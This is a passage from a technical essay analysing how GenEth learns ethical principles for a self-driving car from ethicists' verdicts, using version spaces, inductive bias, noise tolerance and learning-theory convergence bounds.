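> lane ≥ 1, or collision ≥ 1, or harm ≥ 1, or speed ≥ 3, or (speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1), or (speed ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −1), or (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and speed ≥ −3 and harm ≥ −1).

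Every one of these clauses except "speed ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −1" appears in the relearned or the repaired principle. Anderson and Anderson wanted a most general principle. GenEth's result is not quite that, since *G* accepts 970 more profiles, but it is much closer to *G* than to *S*.

Only 3,290 profiles, or 18 percent, are settled. The number grew with each verdict:

| After case | Settled profiles |
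|---|---|
| 1 | 750 |
| 2 | 1,750 |
| 3 | 1,930 |
| 4 | 2,250 |
| 5 | 2,586 |
| 6 | 3,290 |

Presenting the cases in another order would change the intermediate figures but not the last one. For example, if Case 6 had come before Case 4, Case 4 would have settled nothing new, even though GenEth's redundant collision clause comes from Case 4 alone.

### Ties that nobody judged

Each choice between two actions appears on the grid as a profile and its mirror image, and a principle can accept one of them, both or neither. The following table shows the number of profiles in each group.

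| Principle | Accepts | Only one of the profile and its mirror image accepted | Both accepted | Neither accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S* | 1,645 | 3,290 | 0 | 14,935 |
| GenEth's principle | 15,610 | 5,230 | 12,995 | 0 |
| Repaired principle | 16,080 | 4,290 | 13,935 | 0 |
| *G* | 16,580 | 3,290 | 14,935 | 0 |

GenEth's principle accepts both in 71 percent of cases, and the Andersons' ordering treats these as ties. The ties arise because the search starts with a principle that accepts every pair of actions, which Anderson and Anderson interpret as meaning that all actions are equally preferable. The learner then narrows the principle until it accepts no negative cases. The assumption of equality remains wherever the verdicts didn't force the learner to remove anything. Anderson and Anderson let a robot carry out any of the actions tied for first place, so the assumption affects what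 the robot does.

Some of these ties are absurd. The profile (1, −2, −2, −4, −4), in the usual order of collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm, describes an action that is one step better than the alternative at avoiding collisions and as much worse as possible on everything else. The collision clause accepts this profile and several other clauses accept it with the signs reversed, so the system may choose either action. Only the all-zero profile, where neither action does better on any duty, is a tie by definition.

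The table also shows that on 14,935 profiles, *S* accepts neither action over the other and *G* accepts each over the other. A system that kept both boundaries would mark these profiles as unsettled. GenEth's principle treats 12,995 of them as ties. On the other 1,940 it recommends one action as firmly as it does on a settled profile, so over a third of its 5,230 one-sided answers go beyond what the verdicts imply.

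### The driver slightly over the limit

Mild speeding is one of those 1,940, assuming as before that taking control has the profile (0, 0, −2, 2, 0). The GenEth paper doesn't print the scores for this test question.

The version space leaves open how much speeding justifies an intervention, but two verdicts narrow the range. In Case 5, where the speed differential was 4, the ethicist wanted the system to take control. In the negative version of Case 1, which has the same profile except for a speed differential of 0, the ethicist wanted the driver left alone. The threshold lies somewhere between those two values, and the verdicts don't narrow it further.

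Three principles that fit all six verdicts put it in different places. The third in the table is the weighted sum, with weights of 2 for lane and harm and 1 for the other duties. It also belongs to the version space, because raising a differential can never lower a sum with positive weights.

| Speed differential | Version space | GenEth's principle | Repaired principle | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
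| 0 | leave alone | leave alone | leave alone | leave alone |
| 1 | open | tie | leave alone | leave alone |
| 2 | open | take control | leave alone | tie |
| 3 | open | take control | tie | take control |
| 4 | take control | take control | take control | take control |

At a differential of 2, the three principles lead to all three possible answers. Each principle fits every verdict it had to fit, so none of these answers comes from a mistake in learning.

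A seventh verdict on mild speeding would help whichever way it went. "Take control" would settle 320 more profiles, including the one with a speed differential of 3, and leave only a differential of 1 open in this table. "Leave alone" would settle 120 more, including the one with a differential of 1, and leave only a differential of 3 open. A program can work out such figures before asking, and use them to decide which question is worth an ethicist's time. (The project's ethicist sided with GenEth on this question, but only as an answer in a test, not as a new training case.)

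The other new driving question in the test concerned a driver who brakes for a bale of hay with no vehicle behind. If the driver's braking works as well as the system's would, taking control affects only the driver's autonomy, and its profile is (0, 0, −2, 0, 0). This is the negative version of Case 1, which had already settled the question in favor of leaving the driver alone. On these codings, only the mild speeding question tested how GenEth fills a gap in the verdicts.

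### Why some bias is necessary

Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no restrictions could not generalize at all, so an unrestricted language would not be a workable alternative to lower bounds, even if lower bounds prejudge some ethical questions. If the language could express every set of profiles, then for each theory that fits the verdicts and accepts a given unjudged profile, another theory would fit the verdicts equally well and differ only in rejecting that profile. The version space would therefore be split exactly in half on every unjudged profile. After six driving verdicts, the only settled profiles would be the 12 that appear in the cases.

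A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever lets it go beyond its examples. The bias in GenEth's language consists of two assumptions, that only the duty differentials matter and that doing better on a duty never counts against an action. They increase the number of settled profiles from 12 to 3,290. They are also easy to state as ethical claims, so people can argue about them directly. For example, someone who thinks a torturer's enjoyment makes the torture worse shouldn't use this language with a duty to produce pleasure.

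Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, proposed measuring the strength of a bias by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension. This is the size of the largest set of examples that the language can divide into accepted and rejected ones in every possible way. A lower dimension means a stronger bias. Suppose each concept is a range of sizes, such as "between 5 and 12." Ranges can divide any two distinct sizes in all four ways. With three sizes, no range includes the smallest and the largest but leaves out the middle one, so the dimension is 2.

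For the driving grid, the dimension is 5 if a principle may have only one clause and 1,425 if it may have any number. A principle that accepts a profile must also accept every profile that is at least as high on every duty. Principles can therefore divide a set of profiles in every possible way only if no profile in the set is at least as high as another on every duty. The largest such set contains the 1,425 profiles whose differentials add up to zero. Cases 2 and 6 settle four of these. Each subset of the other 1,421 gives a different principle that fits the six verdicts, so the version space has at least 2¹⁴²¹ members, a number with 428 digits.

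A stronger bias, such as also requiring preferences to be transitive, would settle more profiles. If one action beats a second by the profile in Case 3, and the second beats a third by the profile in Case 6, then the first must beat the third. Transitivity would therefore settle the sum of the two profiles, (0, 0, 0, −2, 4), which is open in GenEth's language.

Restricting the language to weighted sums would rule out still more principles, but it would not settle mild speeding. Case 5 requires the weight on speed to be more than half the weight on autonomy. Taking control from a mildly speeding driver would be justified only if the weight on speed were greater than the weight on autonomy, and the six verdicts allow it to be higher or lower. Answers obtained this way are also only as reliable as the restriction, which already failed in the medical dilemma.

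### Asking instead of guessing

A system that keeps both boundaries can act on settled profiles and ask an ethicist about the rest. When two members of the version space disagree about a profile, either may be the correct theory, so any answer the system gives might be wrong. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener proved in 2010 that a classifier that abstains exactly when the consistent hypotheses disagree answers as many questions as any error-free method can.

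The *knows what it knows* framework, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008, counts the abstentions instead. A learner must either predict accurately or abstain, and a good learner abstains only a limited number of times. The basic strategy is to keep a version space and abstain when its members disagree. The true answer then eliminates at least one of them.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), by Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, applies this idea to irreversible mistakes. It studies an agent that can consult a mentor a limited number of times. The paper proves that, in general, the agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behavior comes from a simple enough class and the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations, the rate of asking can fall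 toward zero while the agent performs almost as well as the mentor. Mitchell's point about bias applies here too, because an agent that can't generalize will keep needing help.

A moving car can't wait for an ethicist's answer, though, and leaving the driver alone is one of the two actions being judged. Of the 3,645 profiles in which taking control lowers the autonomy score by 2, every principle in the version space favors taking control in 295 and leaving the driver alone in 465. The car would need a default for the other 2,885, and the boundaries don't supply one. If the default is to leave the driver alone, the car will do nothing in some cases where a person could be harmed, such as when a driver swerves back toward someone at the roadside and the danger scores slightly lower than in Case 6. Engineers therefore have to question the ethicist earlier, while they are designing the car or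 when they review recorded trips, and they can begin with the open profiles that actually occur on roads.

The Andersons hold that machines should not decide where ethicists disagree. An open profile is different, because the ethicists might agree on it immediately if asked.

A system can look for open questions with less computation by comparing a few principles that fit the verdicts, such as several proposals from a language model, and asking for a verdict whenever they differ. Comparing the three principles in the speeding table would have caught that case. But a few principles can happen to agree on a case that the verdicts leave open. Suppose the system could prevent serious harm by accelerating slightly past the speed limit, perhaps to avoid a truck approaching from behind. Taking control then has the profile (0, 0, −2, −1, 2), and all three principles select it. None of the six verdicts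 covers an intervention that breaks the speed limit, and *G* also accepts the opposite action, through the one clause that neither learned principle contains. Most people would probably want the car to accelerate, but the verdicts so far don't imply that it should.

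## When no principle in the language fits the verdicts

A version space can also become empty, which means that no principle in the language fits all the verdicts. In an invented seventh case, a test driver alone on a closed track is going far over the car's speed limit. The driver is the only person in danger and has accepted the risk, so the ethicist says not to take control. Taking control has the profile (0, 0, −2, 4, 2), again in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm, and the principle must reject it.

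No principle in GenEth's language can reject the track profile and still fit Case 5, where the driver was speeding for no apparent reason. The ethicist wanted the system to take control in Case 5, so the principle must accept that case's profile, (0, 0, −2, 4, 0). The track profile is at least as good on every duty, so any clause whose lower bounds admit the Case 5 profile also admits the track profile.

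In candidate elimination, this verdict empties both boundaries. The only member of *S* accepts the track profile, so the algorithm removes it. *G* can keep only theories at least as general as some member of *S*, and *S* is now empty, so *G* loses all its members too.

Every conflict in this language has the same form. Let *p* and *q* be the profiles of the preferred actions in two cases. The principle must accept *p* and reject −*q*, the mirror image of *q*. It can't do both if −*q* is at least as high as *p* on every duty, which happens exactly when *p* + *q* has no number above zero. For Case 5 and the track, the sum is

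(0, 0, −2, 4, 0) + (0, 0, 2, −4, −2) = (0, 0, 0, 0, −2).

*S* fits all the verdicts if no two cases conflict in this way and no case conflicts with itself. A case conflicts with itself if the preferred action is no better on any duty. Checking seven driving cases takes 28 additions, which also show that the track verdict conflicts with Case 6, the person ahead.

The track profile was one of the 3,290 settled profiles, and the settled answer was to take control. A new verdict can empty this version space only by contradicting a settled answer or by preferring an action that is no better on any duty. A program that asks ethicists only about open profiles will therefore hardly ever detect that its language is too limited, so it should sometimes ask about settled profiles too.

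### What an empty version space proves

In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) treat an empty version space as proof that the language is wrong only if the trainer labeled every example correctly. Without that assumption, the ethicist may have misjudged the track or Cases 5 and 6, or someone may have scored one of them incorrectly. The conflict looks the same whichever happened.

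The verdicts can be wrong even when the version space still has members. Reversing the verdict in Case 1 would empty it immediately, because the preferred action would then be worse on autonomy and no better on anything else. Reversing the verdict in Case 4, the bale of hay, would also empty it, because the new verdict would contradict the one in Case 6. But if the ethicist had made a mistake in any one of the other four cases, some principles would still fit all six verdicts, and those principles would all give the same wrong verdict in that case.

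### Allowing for mistakes

*Classifier Learning from Noisy Data as Probabilistic Evidence Combination* (Norton and Hirsh, 1992) distinguishes learners that assume their data are correct, learners that tolerate errors, and learners that exploit what they know about the errors. Hirsh's extension of version spaces takes the last approach.

Candidate elimination uses each case to delete theories. *Incremental Version-Space Merging* (Hirsh) instead gives each piece of information its own version space, containing every theory it leaves possible, and then intersects these spaces. The result is the same when the cases are error-free, but a case's version space can now also include theories that get it slightly wrong.

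*Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency* (Hirsh, 1990) uses this for data in which a small change to the description of any bad example would make it a good one. The learner keeps theories that classify an example correctly or miss it by only a small amount. *The Common Order-Theoretic Structure of Version Spaces and ATMS's* (Gunter, Ngair and colleagues, 1990) works out which languages keep the boundaries finite during merging. A finite grid like the one for driving always keeps them finite.

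If every differential in the driving cases may be off by one point, a positive case only requires the principle to accept the profile one point higher on every duty, up to the top of each range. A single principle can then fit all seven verdicts. However, the original six verdicts now settle only 944 profiles, down from 3,290, and those 944 don't include the six cases the ethicist judged directly. Some of the principles the program keeps would also explain the track verdict by a one-point error in the lane score, which has nothing to do with why the ethicist left the driver alone.

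Hirsh's method requires a known limit on the size of the errors. Hong and Tseng (1997), in *A Generalized Version Space Learning Algorithm for Noisy and Uncertain Data*, remove this requirement by keeping a fixed number of the most consistent hypotheses in each boundary, even if those hypotheses misclassify some examples. In a test on 150 iris flowers of three species, their method averaged 96 percent accuracy, the same as Hirsh's.

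They also let the trainer attach a certainty to each example, from −1 (definitely negative) to 1 (definitely positive). A certainty of 0.6 makes an example count as 0.8 of a positive one and 0.2 of a negative one. A trainer could use this to score a case on which four ethicists outvote a fifth. Anderson and Anderson considered a similar scheme, in which each clause would have a probability reflecting the size of the majority behind its training cases.

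Choosing the most consistent rule has a theoretical justification. Angluin and Laird showed that it is sufficient when the teacher's errors are random and independent and affect fewer than half of the examples on average. It usually needs only a feasible number of examples, but six or seven verdicts are very few for a statistical argument. Ethicists' mistakes may not be independent either, since ethicists read the same books and may share blind spots. Laird (1993) warns in *Weighing Hypotheses* that systematic errors can favor bad hypotheses over good ones.

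Any principle that fits the track case must get both Case 5 and Case 6 wrong, so the most consistent principles fit the six old verdicts but not the new one. If the ethicist was right about the track, the program would be discarding its only evidence that a duty is missing.

### Adding a term to the language

The alternative is to trust the verdicts and change the language. Utgoff and Mitchell worked by hand through an example from a program that learns when to use a method for solving integrals. The method works for the fifth and seventh powers of the cosine but not for an even power. The program's language has terms for particular numbers and for integers in general, but no term that covers 5 and 7 and leaves out the even number.

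A program could combine existing terms into "5 or 7" or "any integer except the even example." Both fit the examples, but neither explains why the method worked. Utgoff and Mitchell preferred to analyze this. The method ends with the integral of a polynomial, and working backward through its steps shows that (*c* − 1)/2 must be an integer, where *c* is the original exponent. This condition defines "odd integer," which also covers 9 and 11. They would choose this term over "5 or 7" because it is more general and the analysis has already shown that it is sufficient.

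They expected many suggested terms to be wrong. The learner would therefore add a term provisionally, withdraw it if necessary, and request an example on which rival suggestions disagree. It would also have to place the term among the existing ones, which can be difficult. For example, a program can easily infer from the definition of an odd integer that it is a real number, but needs some arithmetic to infer that it is an integer.

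Utgoff developed the approach further in *Shift of Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (1986). Schlimmer (1987) credits Utgoff and Mitchell with perhaps the first work on languages that are too restrictive. He says Utgoff's later method detects a shortcoming and then starts a procedure to relax the language. Schlimmer's own system, STAGGER, adjusts its representation continuously.

On the track, "5 or 7" would correspond to an exception for very high speeds combined with some danger, and "odd integer" to consent to the risk. A case in which the speeding driver has a passenger who never agreed to the ride would help decide between them. But the integration program has a definition of a solved integral and can work backward from it. An ethical learner has no such definition of a right action, so the analysis has to come from the ethicist's reasons for the verdict.

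Inductive logic programming has a version of this step called *predicate invention*, in which the learner defines a term that nobody supplied. CIGOL, which Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine introduced in 1988, invented such terms and prompted the user to name them. An invented term can summarize a pattern in the existing descriptions, but it can't separate two cases with identical descriptions. Separating them requires new information about the cases, which a new duty provides.

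### Representations that change

Alan Bundy and Fiona McNeill, whose work inspired GenEth's changing vocabulary, had a broader idea than either of these methods. In AI, a *fluent* is something whose value can change over time, such as a robot's position. They wanted a system's representation to be a fluent, because no fixed representation suits every problem it will meet. They had worked on a planning program that treated a failed plan as a sign that its concepts differed from those of the other programs it dealt with, and then repaired its own concepts.

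Bundy's group later generalized the idea to logical theories. In 2018, Xue Li, Bundy and Alan Smaill presented the ABC Repair System, named for abduction, belief revision and conceptual change. It takes a theory, statements that should follow from it and statements that should not, much like positive and negative cases. It can add or delete rules and conditions, as FORTE can, and it can also rename a term or give it an extra argument.

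In one of the group's examples, a theory implies that a swan named Bruce is white because Bruce is German, Germans are European and European swans are white. But Bruce is not white. The system could delete a rule or split "European" into two terms, one for varieties of swan and one for where a swan lives. The split keeps all the rules and removes the false conclusion. A similar split would suit the track case, where "harm" covers both risks that people have accepted and risks that others impose on them. Someone still has to choose the repair, because logic alone can't determine which is right.

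GenEth's representation changes in a simpler way. The ethicist decides what a new feature means, and the program only redefines its data structures to include it, using a facility of the programming language Lisp.

### The contradictions that GenEth looks for

Anderson and Anderson describe a test for a missing feature. If two cases have the same features to the same degrees, an action can't be right in one and the comparable action wrong in the other. So if two cases with the same scores get opposite verdicts, and both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in a way the scores don't show. The ethicist then either adds a feature that only one case has or widens the scale of an existing feature to show a difference of degree.

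The published driving example never needs this test, because the ethicist enters speed and harm with Case 3, before any verdict depends on them. Without those duties, only collision, lane and autonomy would remain, and taking control in Case 5 would have the profile (0, 0, −2). Taking control in Case 1 has the same profile but the opposite verdict, so GenEth would detect a contradiction. Adding speed would resolve it, but a wider scale for autonomy would not, because taking control would still be worse on autonomy and no better on anything else.

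The test is too narrow. Case 5 and the track have different profiles, so GenEth would find no contradiction between them and would then search for a principle that doesn't exist. The published algorithm has no step for this situation. Summing the profiles of the preferred actions would catch the problem. It would also catch everything the existing test does, because identical profiles with opposite verdicts always sum to zero.

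Once the program has found the conflict, the Andersons' remedies do work. The ethicist could add a duty to respect people's consent to risk, on which taking control scores 2 lower on the track and makes no difference in the six older cases. The principle below then fits all seven verdicts:

> lane ≥ 1, or collision ≥ 1, or (harm ≥ 1 and consent ≥ −1), or (speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1 and consent ≥ −1), or (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1), or consent ≥ 1.

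Alternatively, the ethicist could widen the autonomy scale so that overriding a test driver loses 4 points instead of 2. That also makes it possible to fit all seven verdicts. But the driver's autonomy does not cover passengers, whom a duty about consent would cover.

### Duties that can count either way

Both remedies assume that each duty always counts in the same direction. Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, reject this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls their central doctrine the holism of reasons, according to which a feature that makes one action better can make another worse and make no difference to a third. For example, an action's illegality is often a reason against it, but it can be a reason in favor when the action is a protest against a law that interferes with private life.

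GenEth's language can handle part of this doctrine. A feature that makes no difference in some cases is no problem, since a clause can simply leave it out. A feature that reverses direction can be a problem. If obeying the law sometimes counts against an action, then doing better on that duty can turn a right action into a wrong one, and the set of preferred profiles is no longer upward-closed. (The reversal doesn't always show up in the verdicts, because other duties may outweigh it.)

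One could accommodate reversals by allowing upper bounds too, such as "harm is at most 1." The more duties have them, the less the six original verdicts imply:

| Duties that may count either way | Settled profiles |
|---|---|
| none | 3,290 |
| harm | 1,840 |
| harm and speed | 520 |
| all five | 12 |

Letting only harm count either way would remove the conflict between the track and Case 5, but not the conflict between the track and Case 6, which have the same harm differential and differ only in speed. If all five duties can count either way, a clause can pick out any single profile, so the language can express every set of profiles. A learner using this language is Mitchell's unrestricted learner, which can't generalize at all.

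Particularists needn't be troubled by this, because they don't expect old cases to settle new ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparing a case with a similar one shows how things might well be, not how they must be. An experienced judge knows the ways cruelty can matter, much as a speaker knows the uses of "and." That may describe a wise person well, but it gives a program very little basis for deciding a case without the judge.

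Generalists, who think that moral judgment depends on principles, can reply that the features were too coarse. Perhaps harm counts against an action only when the victim never agreed to it, and obeying a law counts in the action's favor only when the law is just. If the features include these distinctions, each duty has a fixed direction again, and lower bounds are enough.

The reply is plausible for the track, where most people would mention the driver's consent without prompting. But narrowing a principle can excuse too much. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who lies to strangers but not to friends applies "don't lie" inconsistently but applies "don't lie to your friends" consistently. The narrower principle fits the person's judgments, but it may not be impartial.

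### When a good fit is no longer evidence

If the ethicist can add features freely, a single new duty is enough to make a principle fit any set of verdicts. Suppose the ethicist adds a duty called "rightness" and scores the preferred action one point higher on it in every case. The principle "rightness ≥ 1" then accepts every positive case and rejects every negative one. This would work equally well if all the verdicts were reversed, because the ethicist would reverse the scores too.

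Nobody would add that duty openly. But an ethicist who scores "respect" or "fairness" after deciding on the verdict could gradually produce the same result without meaning to. To guard against this, someone who doesn't know the verdicts could score the new duty in both the old and new cases.

Laird uses number sequences to describe the same problem. A complicated enough formula can produce any finite sequence, so a learner could switch to a more complicated formula after every mistake. He calls this "simple memorization, not learning." In his method, a hypothesis gets no credit for data that arrived before the learner introduced it. The estimated chance that its next prediction is correct starts at one half and rises to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* correct predictions in a row.

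By this standard, when a duty is added to a principle, the estimated chance that its next prediction is correct returns to one half, however many old verdicts it fits. After five correct predictions, the estimate is 6/7. It takes 28 correct predictions in a row to be 95 percent confident that the principle is wrong less than a tenth of the time. The project's ethicist agreed with GenEth on both new driving questions in the Ethical Turing Test, which supports 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below 63 percent. Laird's model is crude because it treats predictions as independent and every error rate as equally likely at the start, but it distinguishes predicting a new verdict from fitting one already known.

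### Scoring the old cases again

Adding a duty also changes what the old verdicts imply. GenEth gives earlier cases a score of zero on the new duty, which may be wrong. For instance, if the weaving driver in Case 2 had also accepted the risk, that case would need a new score for consent.

Even if all the zeros are correct, the old verdicts settle a smaller share of the grid. If consent differentials range from −2 to 2, the number of profiles rises from 18,225 to 91,125, and the six original verdicts settle 11 percent of them instead of 18 percent. The track verdict raises this to 12 percent. Profiles that had a settled answer in the old language may be open when consent is at stake. The earlier guarantee that settled answers are correct required the language to contain a correct principle, and it fails for any answer that depended on leaving consent out.

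The learner has to rebuild its version space, and it may need the original cases to do so. If every old score on consent is zero, the learner can add "consent ≥ 0" to each clause of *S*. But if the ethicist rescores Case 4, the boundaries are not enough, because Case 6 already implied everything in Case 4 and *S* has no separate clause for it. Candidate elimination can discard cases after using them only while the language stays fixed.

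Widening a scale raises a similar question about the old scores. In Case 3, where the driver is speeding to a hospital, the ethicist scored harm at −1 for taking control and 1 for leaving the driver alone, which were then the ends of the scale. Case 4 extended the scale to run from −2 to 2, and the ethicist used the new extremes for being hit from behind, but the hospital scores stayed the same. Taken at face value, the scores imply that getting the passenger to the hospital matters less for preventing harm than avoiding a rear-end collision. The ethicist may have meant that, or may have meant "as serious as possible" in both cases. If Case 3 also deserved the new extremes, its harm differential would be 4 instead of 2, and 120 of the 3,290 settled profiles would become open again.

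## Whether revision converges, and on what

A learner's principle may fit every verdict so far and still need to change after the next one. Whether the changes ever stop depends on the ethicist as well as the method.

### Identification in the limit

In 1964 E. Mark Gold introduced a definition of learning that sets no deadline. It was a popular formal model until the 1980s, according to Shafer's *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021). In Gold's 1967 paper, a learner receives an endless stream of information about an unknown language and guesses the language after each item. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if, after finitely many guesses, it reaches a correct one and never changes it. A method succeeds on a class of languages only if it does this for every language in the class.

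The learner may never know that it has succeeded. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) puts it, borrowing from William James, "no bell tolls" when science finds the right answer. Its example is an ornithologist who examines one raven after another. A bold ornithologist concludes from the first black raven that all ravens are black, and changes this answer only after seeing a raven of another color. A skeptical ornithologist claims nothing beyond what the observations imply. The bold ornithologist settles on the right answer whatever color the ravens are, but the skeptic never answers the question if all ravens are black.

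GenEth is bold in this sense. A system that acts only on settled profiles is in the skeptic's position, because it never answers a question that the verdicts don't settle.

### Why Shapiro's system converges

Shapiro proved that his system identifies theories in the limit. As Muggleton and De Raedt explain, the proof covers theories for which a known function limits how long a proof of each true fact can be, so that the system knows when to stop looking for one. GenEth's principles meet this condition trivially, since every proof has a single step. The theorem also has four premises that matter more for ethics:

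- The facts that the learner receives are true.
- Every relevant fact eventually arrives.
- The language contains a correct theory.
- The refinement operator is complete, so the learner can reach that theory.

Laird's *Inductive Inference by Refinement* (1986) treated the problem more abstractly. Kawasaki and colleagues reproduce one of his procedures, which queues refinements of whole theories and shows why the premises are enough. The learner starts with the most general theory and moves to the next one in the queue whenever a case refutes the current one. It refines a refuted theory only if that theory accepts every positive case so far.

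Since the operator is complete, a finite chain of refinements leads from the most general theory to a correct one. Every theory in this chain is at least as general as the correct one, so it accepts all the positive cases. Only a negative case can refute it, and then the next theory in the chain joins the queue. Each theory has finitely many refinements, so only finitely many theories are ahead of that next theory in the queue. Each wrong theory among them is eventually refuted, because every relevant case arrives. The learner therefore reaches a correct theory after finitely many steps and never leaves it, because no true fact contradicts it.

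The proof doesn't hold if any of its premises is false. A false fact can make the learner permanently discard the correct theory, and a missing fact can leave it with a wrong theory. If the operator is incomplete, like the ρ0 that van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng examined, the learner may never generate the correct theory.

GenEth's language allows a much simpler argument. Apart from the all-zero profile, the driving grid consists of 9,112 pairs of a profile and its mirror image. If a learner's principle always fits every stored verdict, the learner can be wrong only about a pair that nobody has judged yet. It can therefore make at most 9,112 mistakes if the verdicts are true and the language contains a correct principle.

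This argument applies whether the learner repairs its old principle or starts over each time, so convergence is no reason to prefer Shapiro's method to GenEth's. FORTE has no such guarantee, because it can stop at a local maximum while its theory still gets a stored case wrong.

### Verdicts that change

Most of learning theory assumes that the truth does not change while the learner looks for it. For example, *A Universal Method of Scientific Inquiry* (Osherson, Stob and Weinstein, 1992) assumes that one structure is fixed at the start and that every later observation describes it.

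Ethicists are less steady than that, and the Andersons' method encourages them to change their minds. In reflective equilibrium, a person who finds that a plausible principle conflicts with an intuition may give up either one. An ethicist who has judged 30 cases may therefore no longer agree with the verdict on the second. If the ethicist withdraws that verdict and the program relearns the principle, the program can still converge after any finite number of such changes, since the proof applies again from the last change onward. But nobody can tell which change is the last, and if the ethicist keeps changing verdicts indefinitely, the program has no fixed principle to converge on.

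The learner may also influence the verdicts, because GenEth displays its current principle in words as the ethicist enters cases. An ethicist with no firm view about a driver who is mildly speeding may find reasonable, and confirm, whichever answer the displayed principle favors. The relearned driving principle favors taking control, while the repaired one favors leaving the driver alone. The two learners would then converge on different principles, with no sign of error in the verdicts. The ethicist could reduce this risk by judging each case before seeing the program's recommendation.

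### Cases that nobody supplies

Anderson and colleagues studied a medical dilemma with 18 forms, so an ethicist could judge all of them in an afternoon. Driving has thousands of profiles, and GenEth's published example covers six of them.

The learner doesn't need a verdict on every profile. Kawasaki and colleagues call a stream of examples *sufficient* if only correct theories fit all of it, and a few well-chosen cases can be enough. But someone has to think of those cases. Ethicists tend to choose clear or instructive cases, and may never consider an odd combination of circumstances until a car encounters it. A principle that is wrong only about that combination can then go uncorrected indefinitely.

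The premise that the language contains a correct principle fails if a relevant duty is missing, and perhaps if particularists are right. Osherson and colleagues describe a method that, in their setting, solves every problem that any method could solve. Even where success is impossible, it never settles on a false hypothesis, but keeps changing its answer or stops giving one. However, the principle a self-driving car uses on any given day could still be false. The result also assumes that the background theory is true and that the data are accurate and complete.

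The remaining premise causes no difficulty. Raising one lower bound at a time is a complete refinement operator for GenEth's language.

### Dispositions or moral truth

If all the premises hold and the learner settles on a principle, it has identified the dispositions that produced a group of ethicists' verdicts. Whether it has also found the moral truth depends on how those dispositions relate to the truth, which the proof doesn't cover.

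Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. On this view, verdicts are evidence about the moral facts, and Ross compared them to sense perceptions. The learner converges on the truth if the ethicists judge correctly, and on any mistake they share. Around 1960 most American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. A program that learned from their verdicts could have converged quickly on a principle for withholding the diagnosis, and other doctors would have confirmed it.

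Realism also doesn't imply that anyone can find the truth. Kelly and Glymour (2022), in *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, discuss convergent realism, which on one reading holds that scientific inquiry eventually answers every clear question. They use learning theory to work out when this ideal is achievable. A moral realist faces the same problem, because there may be a correct principle for cars that no sequence of human verdicts would ever reveal.

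Anti-realists deny that such independent moral facts exist. Some think that moral judgments express attitudes, and others that correct judgments are the ones we would accept after enough reflection. On these views, converging on human dispositions is not a defect in the learner, because there is nothing further for it to find. But the target may be poorly defined, because an ethicist may have no disposition toward a case nobody has imagined, or one that changes with the order of the cases. And if correct judgments are defined as the ones reflection eventually settles on, convergence can't be independent evidence of correctness.

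Anderson and Anderson reject the relativist claim that all value judgments are relative to societies or individuals, so no action is ethically correct. They reply that ethicists agree about many particular cases, and they expect it to be easier to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. They may be right, and such agreement would give the learner a shared target. But it doesn't refute relativism, because a relativist can accept that ethicists with similar training agree.

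The two possible targets require different tests. To find out whether a principle matches ethicists' dispositions, one can ask other ethicists, as the Ethical Turing Test does. A realist also needs a reason to trust the ethicists other than their agreement with one another, such as an argument for the verdict or an explanation of why people who disagree are mistaken.

### Why at least 712 verdicts may be necessary

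Even with a clear target, exact learning can take a long time. The following bound, calculated for this text, uses the driving grid, where differentials run from −2 to 2 for lane and autonomy and from −4 to 4 for collision, speed and harm. It assumes that the ethicist always prefers one of the two actions.

The bound comes from the same 1,425 zero-sum profiles that gave the language its Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension. To count them, split the duties into two groups. Lane and autonomy add up to *s* in 5 − |*s*| ways. The three other duties add up to 0 in 61 ways, and to 1, 2, 3 and 4 in 60, 57, 52 and 45 ways, with the same counts for the corresponding negative sums. The two groups must cancel, so the total is

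5 × 61 + 2 × (4 × 60 + 3 × 57 + 2 × 52 + 1 × 45) = 1,425.

In the set of zero-sum profiles, no profile is at least as high as another on every duty, because its sum would then be higher. No larger set has this property. A theorem that Nicolaas de Bruijn and colleagues proved in 1951 implies that the grid divides into 1,425 ascending chains, each containing one zero-sum profile, and a set with this property can include at most one profile from each chain.

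One of the 1,425 profiles is all zeros, a tie by definition. The others form 712 pairs of mirror images, and one verdict decides each pair. Two preferred profiles conflict only if their sum has no number above zero. The numbers in the sum of two zero-sum profiles also add up to zero, so at least one is above zero unless the two profiles are mirror images. Some principle in GenEth's language would therefore fit any combination of verdicts the ethicist gave on the 712 pairs.

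Cases elsewhere on the grid may not help. The principles that accept every profile with a positive sum and reject every profile with a negative one can differ only on the 712 pairs, so verdicts on other pairs cannot distinguish them. If the correct principle is one of these, the learner needs all 712 verdicts to identify it and could be wrong 712 times along the way.

The six published verdicts decide only two of the pairs, so the learner could still need another 710.

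Many of these profiles may never occur on a road. In all six cases, taking control lowers the autonomy score by exactly 2. If that holds in every future case, the bound drops, but exact learning can still take at least 290 verdicts, because the 290 profiles in which the other four differentials add up to 1 don't constrain one another.

A program that chooses its own questions needs at most 4,272 of them. It first asks one question about each of the 712 pairs. If a chain passes through an accepted zero-sum profile, the principle must also accept every profile above it in that chain. In each of the 712 chains that pass through a rejected one, the program must find where acceptance begins. At most 16 profiles lie above the rejected one, so repeatedly halving the range takes at most five more questions per chain. The rest of the grid follows by mirroring these answers.

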